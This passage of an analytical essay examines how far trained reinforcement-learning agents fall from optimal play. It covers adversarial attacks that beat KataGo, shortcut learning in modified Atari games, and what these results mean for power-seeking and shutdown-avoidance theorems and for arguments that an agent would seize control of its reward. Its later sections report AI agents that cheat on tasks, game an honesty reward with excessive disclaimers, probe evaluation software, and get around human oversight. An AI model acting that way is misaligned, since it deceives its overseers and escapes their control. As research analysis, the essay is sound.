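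This reply shows that KataGo has a weakness that beginners don't, but it doesn't show that people are harder to exploit overall. Nobody can stop a human player from learning and train an adversary against him for millions of games, so human play may contain equally bad weaknesses that no one has found. People also learn the defense from a verbal explanation, while KataGo has to learn it from examples. A fairer comparison would let the program learn between games, as a person does. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defense, in which the program keeps updating while an attacker searches for weaknesses.

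## Performance after small changes to the environment

Many Atari agents fail after simple changes to the game, including some that make it easier for people. A common reason is that the agent relies on something that predicted the right action in the original game only by coincidence. By contrast, researchers had to train an adversary to discover that KataGo misjudges circular groups.

### Accidental cues

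Suppose the dustiest corner of a flat happens to be next to the sofa. A robot vacuum that has learned to drive to the sofa collects as much dust as one that has learned to look for dust. Training favors neither policy, because both take the same actions and earn the same reward. If the owner moves the sofa, the policy of looking for dust still works, but the policy of driving to the sofa, which researchers call a shortcut, fails.

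Say the cleaner with the shortcut collects 95 grams out of a possible 100 before the sofa moves and 30 out of 100 afterward. Its suboptimality gap on the training task is small:

J_original(best policy) − J_original(trained policy) = 100 − 95 = 5.

The performance drop is a different quantity, which compares the same policy in two environments:

J_original(trained policy) − J_variant(trained policy) = 95 − 30 = 65.

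The gap on the variant is 100 − 30 = 70 grams, because the best policy for the new layout still collects 100. The drop in the agent's score can be very different from this gap. If a change makes a game harder, even a perfect player's score drops. If a change makes it easier, an agent whose score stays the same may be missing many newly available points.

### A lazy opponent in Pong

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) changes Atari games by overwriting their memory while they run, because the games come without source code. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colors of the cars, and setting all ten to zero turns every car black.

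In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. The computer opponent normally follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. The researchers broke this link with a "lazy" opponent, which stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. Their program compares the ball's position in successive steps to find its direction, and while the ball is moving toward the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to where it last touched the ball.

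The variant is no harder than the original game, since the ball obeys the same rules and a stationary opponent should be easier to beat. But PPO agents trained on the original game scored 28.6 points lower on the variant, falling from an average of 16.0 to −12.6. Agents trained on the variant itself reached 18.1. The maximum score is 21, so the first group's gap on the original game was at most 5 points. On the variant, its gap was at least 30.7 points, the difference between the two groups' scores.

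Earlier work by the same group found that Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and that they can't catch the ball when the opponent is hidden. Common methods for explaining a network's decisions did not reveal this. They map the parts of the screen that influence the network, and these maps highlighted both paddles and the ball. An observer could easily conclude that the agent was tracking the ball, because the maps don't show how the network uses each object.

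### Easier games and human players

*HackAtari* compares PPO with people on nine variants. The agents trained for 10 million frames with three seeds, and at least three people practiced each original game before playing both versions.

| Game and change | PPO, original | Same PPO, variant | PPO trained on variant | People, original | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
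| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars one color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
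| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

PPO lost points on every variant, while people gained on all but one-armed Boxing. With so few players, the smaller human gains could be due to chance. The people were poor at Pong, and on its variant they scored about the same as PPO. But the change hardly affected their scores, while PPO went from clearly winning to clearly losing.

The drop in an agent's score after a change can be a poor measure of its suboptimality gap. On a variant of Frostbite where the ice doesn't move, PPO scored only 48 points less than on the original game, but people scored 29,360 on this variant, so PPO's gap there was at least 29,000 points.

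The zeros in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong probably have a different cause from the failure in Pong. Kangaroo awards points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the young kangaroo at the top of the level. PPO had never learned to finish the level, so removing the monkeys took away points it had learned to collect. Agents trained on the variant also scored zero, because they never found the distant reward. In these games, the change reveals an exploration failure that was not apparent from the original score.

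A year later, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) published a much larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, which used 32 variants of 17 games and focused on simplifications. They recruited 160 people and kept the data of 128. Agents trained with several algorithms and network designs performed much worse on simpler versions of their games, while people generally coped well. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to be specific to PPO or to a handful of players. In a short summary of the study, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) mention agents that fail to cross a road where no cars are moving.

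In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern after reprogramming more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets them change things that HackAtari can't, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on 15 of these games and tested it on modified versions without further training. Scores fell for most combinations of game and modification. On several games, simplifying the task or replacing the images of the objects was enough to lower the score.

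They also warn that a lower score doesn't indicate a shortcut when the modification changes the goal or the best policy. For example, if the designers turn a bonus into a penalty, an agent that loses points as a result is still doing what its training rewarded.

### Generated levels in CoinRun and Procgen

Researchers at OpenAI studied a related problem some years earlier by generating game levels automatically. An agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones from the same generator. The generalization gap is the difference between its scores on the training levels and on the new ones.

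Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin. They trained PPO for 256 million steps on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. The table shows the share of levels solved by DQN's usual three-layer network and by a deeper network called IMPALA, averaged over five seeds:

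| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, new | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks had almost no suboptimality gap on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the generalization gap nearly vanished. For the three-layer network, this was partly because its training score had fallen by ten points, so it still failed about one level in eight.

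A policy can also generalize perfectly and still be far from optimal. In a harder version with several coins per level, agents trained on unlimited levels averaged about 15.9 points on both training and new levels after 2 billion steps. After 6 billion steps, the average was about 20.

The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on how much the levels vary. In random mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of those levels but 87% of new ones, and the difference disappeared at around 128,000 training levels. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid.

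Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen and found that agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to generalize to new ones. They also imitated the way agents usually train on Atari, by always starting the agent at the same first level and moving it to the next in a fixed order whenever it succeeded. In most games, the agent became competent at the first several levels. Its scores fell sharply when the researchers put the levels in random order, and they concluded that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

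Training on generated levels keeps an agent from relying on details that change between levels, but the agent can still rely on patterns that all the levels share. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. *HackAtari* describes later experiments showing that agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Testing on new levels from the same generator can't reveal this shortcut, because the coin is at the end there too. An agent can therefore solve 98% of new levels and still fail when the coin is somewhere else.

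### Whether a fixed game is a fair test

An agent trained only on the original Pong was never rewarded for coping with a different opponent, so one can object that its failure on the variant is no evidence of how well it optimizes. A policy could be optimal in the original game and still lose every point in the variant.

The results for agents trained on the variants largely support this objection. In seven of the nine rows of the HackAtari table, PPO learned the changed game about as well as the original or better. Its learning rule and network were good enough, but the agents trained on the original game had no experience with the change. The performance drop should therefore not be added to the suboptimality gap on the training task.

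Comparisons with people are also imperfect because people bring prior experience to a new game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) altered a game so that familiar knowledge no longer applied, for example by disguising its objects. Players needed more than 20 minutes to solve the altered game, compared with about two minutes for the original. A Pong agent is trained only on Pong, so the human results don't show that people would learn more robust rules from the same experience.

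But the objection doesn't help anyone who wants to use the policy. A real robot will meet conditions slightly different from those it trained in, and a high training score doesn't show that it will cope. The objection also fails for Kangaroo, where the variant exposed something the agent had failed to learn about the original game.

### Varied training and object-based inputs

More varied training is the most direct remedy, and the CoinRun figures show that it can work. With only 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the gap by covering random parts of the screen with colored rectangles, penalizing large weights, or normalizing the signals inside the network. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these, either by replacing some actions with random ones or by raising the entropy bonus. Combining several methods brought little extra benefit.

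Another approach gives the agent a list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of pixels. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make an agent more fragile if positions are measured from the corner of the screen. A treasure five pixels to the right of the player then has different coordinates on every platform, so the agent must learn the same response again in each place. The paper's method, ORCA, measures all positions from the player instead.

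They trained PPO with five seeds on 13 Atari games and tested it on three kinds of change. The first was a set of HackAtari variants, the second shifted the whole picture slightly, and the third only reordered the list of objects. They measured losses with the formula

share of performance kept = (return on variant − lowest possible return) / (return on original − lowest possible return).

By this formula, the Pong agent in the earlier study kept (−12.6 + 21) / (16.0 + 21), or 23%, of its original performance. In the table, a score of 1 on the original games equals the usual human baseline, and losses are percentages of the original performance.

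| Input | Network | Score on original games | Loss on HackAtari variants | Loss after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Objects, from screen corner | Simple | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Objects, from player | Simple | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Objects, from screen corner | Transformer | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Objects, from player | Transformer | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

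Relative positions improved the original scores and greatly reduced the losses in the table for both kinds of network. They made little difference in the reordering test, where the simple networks lost 85% to 93% of their performance and the transformers lost almost nothing. The result for shifts follows from the design, since moving everything by the same amount leaves relative positions unchanged. The HackAtari result is more interesting, but it gives little reason to prefer objects to pixels, because the pixel agent also lost only 7%.

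The 7% drop is surprisingly small compared with those in the earlier studies. These agents trained four times as long as those in the 2024 comparison, and the variants may have been milder. The figure is also based on interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of scores, so it could stay at 7% even if the agent failed completely in two of the ten games tested.

The method also depends on perfect information about the objects, which the researchers read from the game's memory, and on a sensible reference point. In a simple game of tag, an agent that measured positions from itself made 22.4 catches per episode, but only 0.7 when it measured them from an irrelevant moving object. Relative positions would not necessarily prevent the shortcut in Pong either, because the opponent's height relative to the agent's own paddle still predicts where the ball is.

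### Pretrained agents

Pretraining might also make agents less fragile. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that uses several pretrained models to represent the game. It learned the original games well, scoring over 20 points in Pong and nearly 300 in Breakout. The researchers then tested it on HackAtari variants alongside a PPO agent that had learned Breakout from scratch in the same number of steps. This comparison is a good way to isolate the effect of pretraining, but the 25 Breakout variants differ only in the colors of the paddle and blocks, so an agent could handle all of them and still rely on a shortcut like the one in Pong.

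General-purpose models can also play a game without being trained on it. *AtariBench* (2026) uses Atari games to test models that take in images and text. A short instruction to stay alive can change both a model's behavior and its score, so the benchmark lets every model play for a fixed time instead of stopping when it runs out of lives.

Recent models' high scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence that broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar tasks, because those games differ far more from an Atari agent's training than a game with a lazy opponent does. But a model can learn the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it, whereas the Atari agents got no further training after each change. A model that adapts quickly may recover from a shortcut it relied on at first.

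Agents can also be trained on many variants of the same game, which has become much faster. With *JAXtari*, PPO can complete 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues propose varying the rules and images during training, but they have so far tested only agents trained on the original games. The CoinRun shortcut suggests that an agent trained with many colors and speeds should be tested by changing something that stayed the same throughout training, such as how the opponent behaves.

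## What the measured gaps imply for models of agents as ideal optimizers

People use the idealized-optimizer model to forecast how well an agent will perform, to prove theorems about how optimal policies behave, and to argue that an advanced agent would interfere with its own reward. The measured gaps apply directly to the forecasts. Their relevance to the theorems and the interference argument is more disputed, because an agent can fall far short of the optimum and still make the choice that the theorems or the argument predict.

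### Forecasts, theorems and reward interference

A model of an agent as an ideal optimizer can forecast its performance on a task as long as the agent's gap on that task is small. The gap is small for some agents, such as the inventory policies within 0.1% of the minimum cost, but not for others, such as PPO on 60 of the 155 BRIDGE tasks. Even when the gap is large, the optimal return is useful as an upper limit on performance.

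*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off for good, settle in the kitchen or settle in the bedroom, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Switching off is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. Someone who knows nothing about the order should therefore expect an optimal cleaner to stay on.

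They define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average runs over many reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2. A room that the cleaner can either stay in or leave for one other room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers.

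The proofs cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The count also weights every arrangement of rewards equally, while designers choose rewards deliberately.

Suppose the cleaner's reward is the reading of a scale under its dustbin. Throughout training, collecting dust and raising the reading amount to the same thing, so the cleaner can't tell from its data which is the goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this ambiguity gives an advanced agent a reason to take control of the reward, here by pressing on the scale. In an article for The Decoder, they conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be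 incompatible with humanity's survival.

The agent plans in an unknown environment, where it has to think of the scale as a possible goal, find a way to press it, and succeed even if people try to stop it. One of the assumptions, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* paraphrases it, is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at any game where winning is possible.

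### Which gap bears on which premise

| Premise | Where it matters | Measurement that casts doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the best available behavior | Theorems, interference | DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge |
| The agent learns to repeat the good behavior it finds | Theorems | On harder tasks, agents' best experience earned two to three times as much as their final policies |
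| The agent pursues the same goal in a new situation | Theorems (when applied to a first shutdown), interference | Pong agents collapsed against a "lazy" opponent |
| An advanced agent is very hard to beat | Interference | An adversary won 97% of games against a superhuman KataGo |

A large gap may weaken the theorems less than the table suggests. Let r be the return the agent gets if it lets itself be switched off. An optimal agent stays on if J(π*) is greater than r. An imperfect agent that correctly compares its own expected return with r also stays on, unless its gap is larger than J(π*) − r.

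Say the best policy collects 100 grams, the trained cleaner collects 40, and a switched-off cleaner collects nothing. The gap of 60 grams is large, but the cleaner still does better by staying on. If switching off earned 50 points for saving electricity, the optimal policy would stay on and the trained cleaner would do better to switch off. So the gap changes the prediction only when the choice is fairly close. (This assumes that the cleaner has learned to make the comparison at all, which is doubtful if it has never met its off switch.)

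The Go results show that a superhuman player can lose, so people might be able to stop an advanced agent by exploiting one of its weaknesses. But the adversary that beat KataGo could itself be beaten by amateurs. An agent might likewise find one flaw in the safeguards around its reward without being better than people at much else.

### Rewards that the agent has never received

The cleaner has never pressed on the scale in training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that an act the agent never took in training has no influence on what the agent becomes. Turner also led the work on the power theorems, so the argument is partly a criticism of how people apply them.

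In Turner's account, reward changes the network only after the agent has acted, by strengthening whatever produced the action. A robot rewarded for putting away trash develops stronger routines for recognizing and moving trash. It may later learn that pressing a button would produce reward, but its training hasn't given it a tendency to seek reward as such, so it has no particular reason to press the button. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't apply, because they require conditions that fail in the real world, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy the robot.

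Turner replies to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally strongly for whatever goes along with the reward. In the earlier example, that would include driving to the sofa beside the dustiest corner.

The exploration failures support the first part of this argument. DQN's training on Montezuma's Revenge contained no reward from the game's later rooms, so those rewards could not have shaped its policy. The failures don't settle the part about what agents aim at, because the suboptimality gap measures only how much reward an agent gets. The cleaner that drives to the sofa has a gap near zero even though it doesn't aim at reward, and one that does aim at reward could have a large gap if it plans badly.

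Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, objected in the essay's comments. He expected that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor reward-seeking over time. Steve Byrnes answered that exploration is incomplete, so an agent may come to value task completion early on, when it coincides with reward, and then avoid situations where the two differ. Richard Ngo added that the agent need not avoid them on purpose, since it may settle on a goal other than reward before training has converged.

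Christiano thought this could work only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, and Lukas Finnveden gave an example where they don't. An agent that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most. Raters make small mistakes throughout training, and ordinary exploration will find them, so the agent doesn't have to stumble on a remote act like pressing the scale. Turner's argument is therefore much stronger for rare, drastic acts than for everyday flattery.

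It is also limited to certain algorithms. Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, and exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe is a planner. If its model of the world is accurate, it can predict what pressing the scale would do without having done it.

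### Theorems for agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It calls a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to outcome A has n rearranged versions that lead to B, with no overlap between them, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. This holds even for crude procedures. For example, a cleaning robot that picks at random among three outcomes, two of which leave it on, stays on two times out of three.

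This result still depends on how well the agent explores. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Montezuma's Revenge, DQN isn't good enough to leave the first room, so changing the rewards in other rooms can't redirect it and the theorem doesn't apply. But if an algorithm can explore a few neighboring rooms and stays in the first one because a key there is worth more than a sword next door, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that more capable algorithms generally will be. On this view, a large exploration gap keeps the theorem from applying, but this obstacle disappears as exploration improves.

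*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that could be shut down in a situation unlike any in its training, and every goal under which its training behavior was optimal. The new states never came up in training, so a goal still fits that behavior after their rewards are swapped. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting gives a goal that makes staying on better, because the agent collects the off state's reward only once. If there are n states the agent can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

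Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent discounts the future very little, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation.

The measured gaps cast doubt on two parts of this setup. The first is the result's assumption that the agent behaves optimally in training. If PPO makes a mistake that lowers its return in a BRIDGE task, the real training reward no longer fits its behavior, and the only goals that do are ones under which the mistake was the best move. The second is the assumption that training produces a goal at all, since the Pong agents may have learned only a rule for moving the paddle.

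A general tendency to seek power is also a limited guide to what even perfect agents will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by power, however power is defined, so the tendency predicts nothing about what the agent will do. It is more informative about agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

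### Smaller gaps and pretrained agents

A gap describes one agent at one stage of training, and many gaps have shrunk with better exploration (Montezuma's Revenge), longer training (Connect Four), or search (Leela's chess endings). An argument about advanced future agents also doesn't require today's agents to be optimal. These points defend the ideal-optimizer model well against gaps in ordinary play, but less well against exploitability, since several rounds of extra training did not protect KataGo from new attacks.

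Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument from undiscovered rewards. A cleaner that learns from scratch would have to press on the scale by accident, but a language model has been trained on text about scales and people who cheat with them. It can produce the idea before the act has been rewarded, and training can then reinforce the act the first time it works. Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the best models are much better than an agent that explores blindly at working out what an unfamiliar environment rewards.

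A language model also has the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner's essay acknowledges that it did not analyze pretraining. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because paying attention to the grader works under almost any reward function. It cites earlier findings that reasoning about the grader increased during the training of OpenAI's o3. If the hypothesis is right, models should become more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader as training continues.

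### Agents that exploit flaws in their tasks

Plenty of evidence now shows that trained agents find solutions nobody wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behavior, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to make itself look successful. Other agents got around human oversight in tasks that involved handling physical objects. These cases show that agents can find flaws, but not how often they do, because the collection includes only surprising behavior.

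Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, measured the frequency. They gave AI agents difficult assignments in which the context made clear that the agent should do its own work, and in most of them they planted a clue to a way of cheating. In one task, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue didn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file did. The table gives the cheating rates of five agents in four of the ten categories:

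| Agent | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Board games | Software engineering | Overall (ten categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 82% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are too limited to find such opportunities. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the clues. They also acted on fewer of the clues they did find, so better search can't fully explain the increase in cheating.

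The figures don't fit an ideal maximizer of the score either. Such an agent would cheat whenever cheating raised its expected score, but most of these agents cheat constantly in some categories and rarely in others. Small changes in the setting also have large effects. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 in general-purpose agent software rather than its maker's software, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step.

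Reading someone else's answer is also far from seizing control of the reward. The agent gets a good result by forbidden means, but it leaves the grading alone and may not care about reward at all. Some incidents that Phan and colleagues cite come closer. Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to address reviewers that their instructions never mentioned, and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The UK AI Security Institute found agents probing the evaluation software for leaks of the solution. These agents were responding to the grading process itself, as Christiano and Finnveden expected, and they didn't need an optimal policy to do so.

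### Too weak or too unreliable

If the best policy is harmful, as when the cleaner could press on the scale, a suboptimality gap may mean that the agent is too weak to find that policy. The gap then protects against the harm only until the agent explores better. A highly capable agent that occasionally fails badly, like KataGo, can also have a gap. In that case, greater capability may lead people to rely on the agent more without making it safe.

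The size of the average gap doesn't distinguish an agent that falls short on every run from one that usually performs optimally but sometimes fails completely. Suppose the best policy for a cleaning robot collects 100 grams of dirt per run. One robot collects 80 grams on every run. Another collects 100 grams on four runs out of five, but falls down the stairs on the fifth and collects nothing. Both have an average gap of 20 grams.

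A standard way of separating consistent from random errors is the formula

average squared error = bias² + variance.

If one cleaning robot always stops 10 cm to the left of its dock, and another stops 10 cm to the left or right at random, both have an average squared error of 100 cm². The first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues applied this kind of split to language models. They define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance across repeated attempts at the same task. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several of them. This suggests that failures on long tasks will often look more like accidents than the steady pursuit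 of a wrong goal.

Consistent failures can be common, and they don't necessarily reveal a goal. Grok 4.7 cheated in at least 98% of episodes in seven of the ten categories, so there was little randomness in whether it cheated in those categories. KataGo blunders with circular groups consistently enough for an opponent to rely on it, but the blunders don't serve any goal of KataGo's. A random failure can also be just as harmful as a consistent one if the agent controls something important.

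### Three alternative models

If the idealized optimizer is a poor description of trained agents, something has to replace it. One option is to treat the agent as nearly optimal with some error. A common version makes the probability of each action proportional to

e^(β × expected return),

where a higher β means fewer errors. Another option is to treat the agent as optimal over what it experienced in training. *What Broke & Why* describes a typical case, in which a language model can't yet solve its problems but gets some reward for putting answers in the right format. Its format score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. Finally, one can treat the agent as a bundle of reinforced habits, or, in Turner's words, "contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication".

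The models differ most clearly when a large reward lies outside the agent's experience. Suppose ordinary cleaning earns 100 points and pressing on the scale earns 1,000, but the cleaner has never pressed it:

| Model | Before the cleaner has ever pressed the scale | After one accidental press in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal optimizer | Presses it at the first opportunity | Presses it every time |
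| Nearly optimal with error | Presses it almost every time | Presses it almost every time |
| Optimal over experience | Cleans as well as its experience allows | Presses it every time |
| Reinforced habits | Cleans as usual, unless an existing habit happens to lead to the scale | Becomes somewhat more likely to press it in similar situations |

The nearly optimal model is least accurate for agents that learn from scratch. With β = 0.01, it gives the cleaner a 99.99% chance of choosing 1,000 points over 100, but only a 52% chance of choosing 100 points over 90. It therefore predicts that errors will be rarest where the most reward is at stake. In Deep Sea and Montezuma's Revenge, agents instead missed the largest rewards completely.

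Treating agents as optimal over their experience explains those failures but overestimates agents in other ways. Tests on deterministic games showed that agents don't reliably repeat their best episodes, which they would do if the assumption were right. The assumption also makes no prediction for states that agents never reached in training.

The habit model fits the Pong agents, which kept following the opponent's paddle, and cheating rates that vary widely with the setting. But it predicts little unless one already knows the agent's habits. It also leaves out search. In chess, Leela's search often picks a different move from the one its raw policy ranks first, and a planning agent could evaluate the scale in the same way.

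Pretrained agents are the hardest case for all of these models. A cleaner run by a language model might press the scale on its first day because it has read about similar tricks. The experience model can account for this if everything the agent has read counts as experience, but then almost any act falls within the agent's experience and the model rules out very little.
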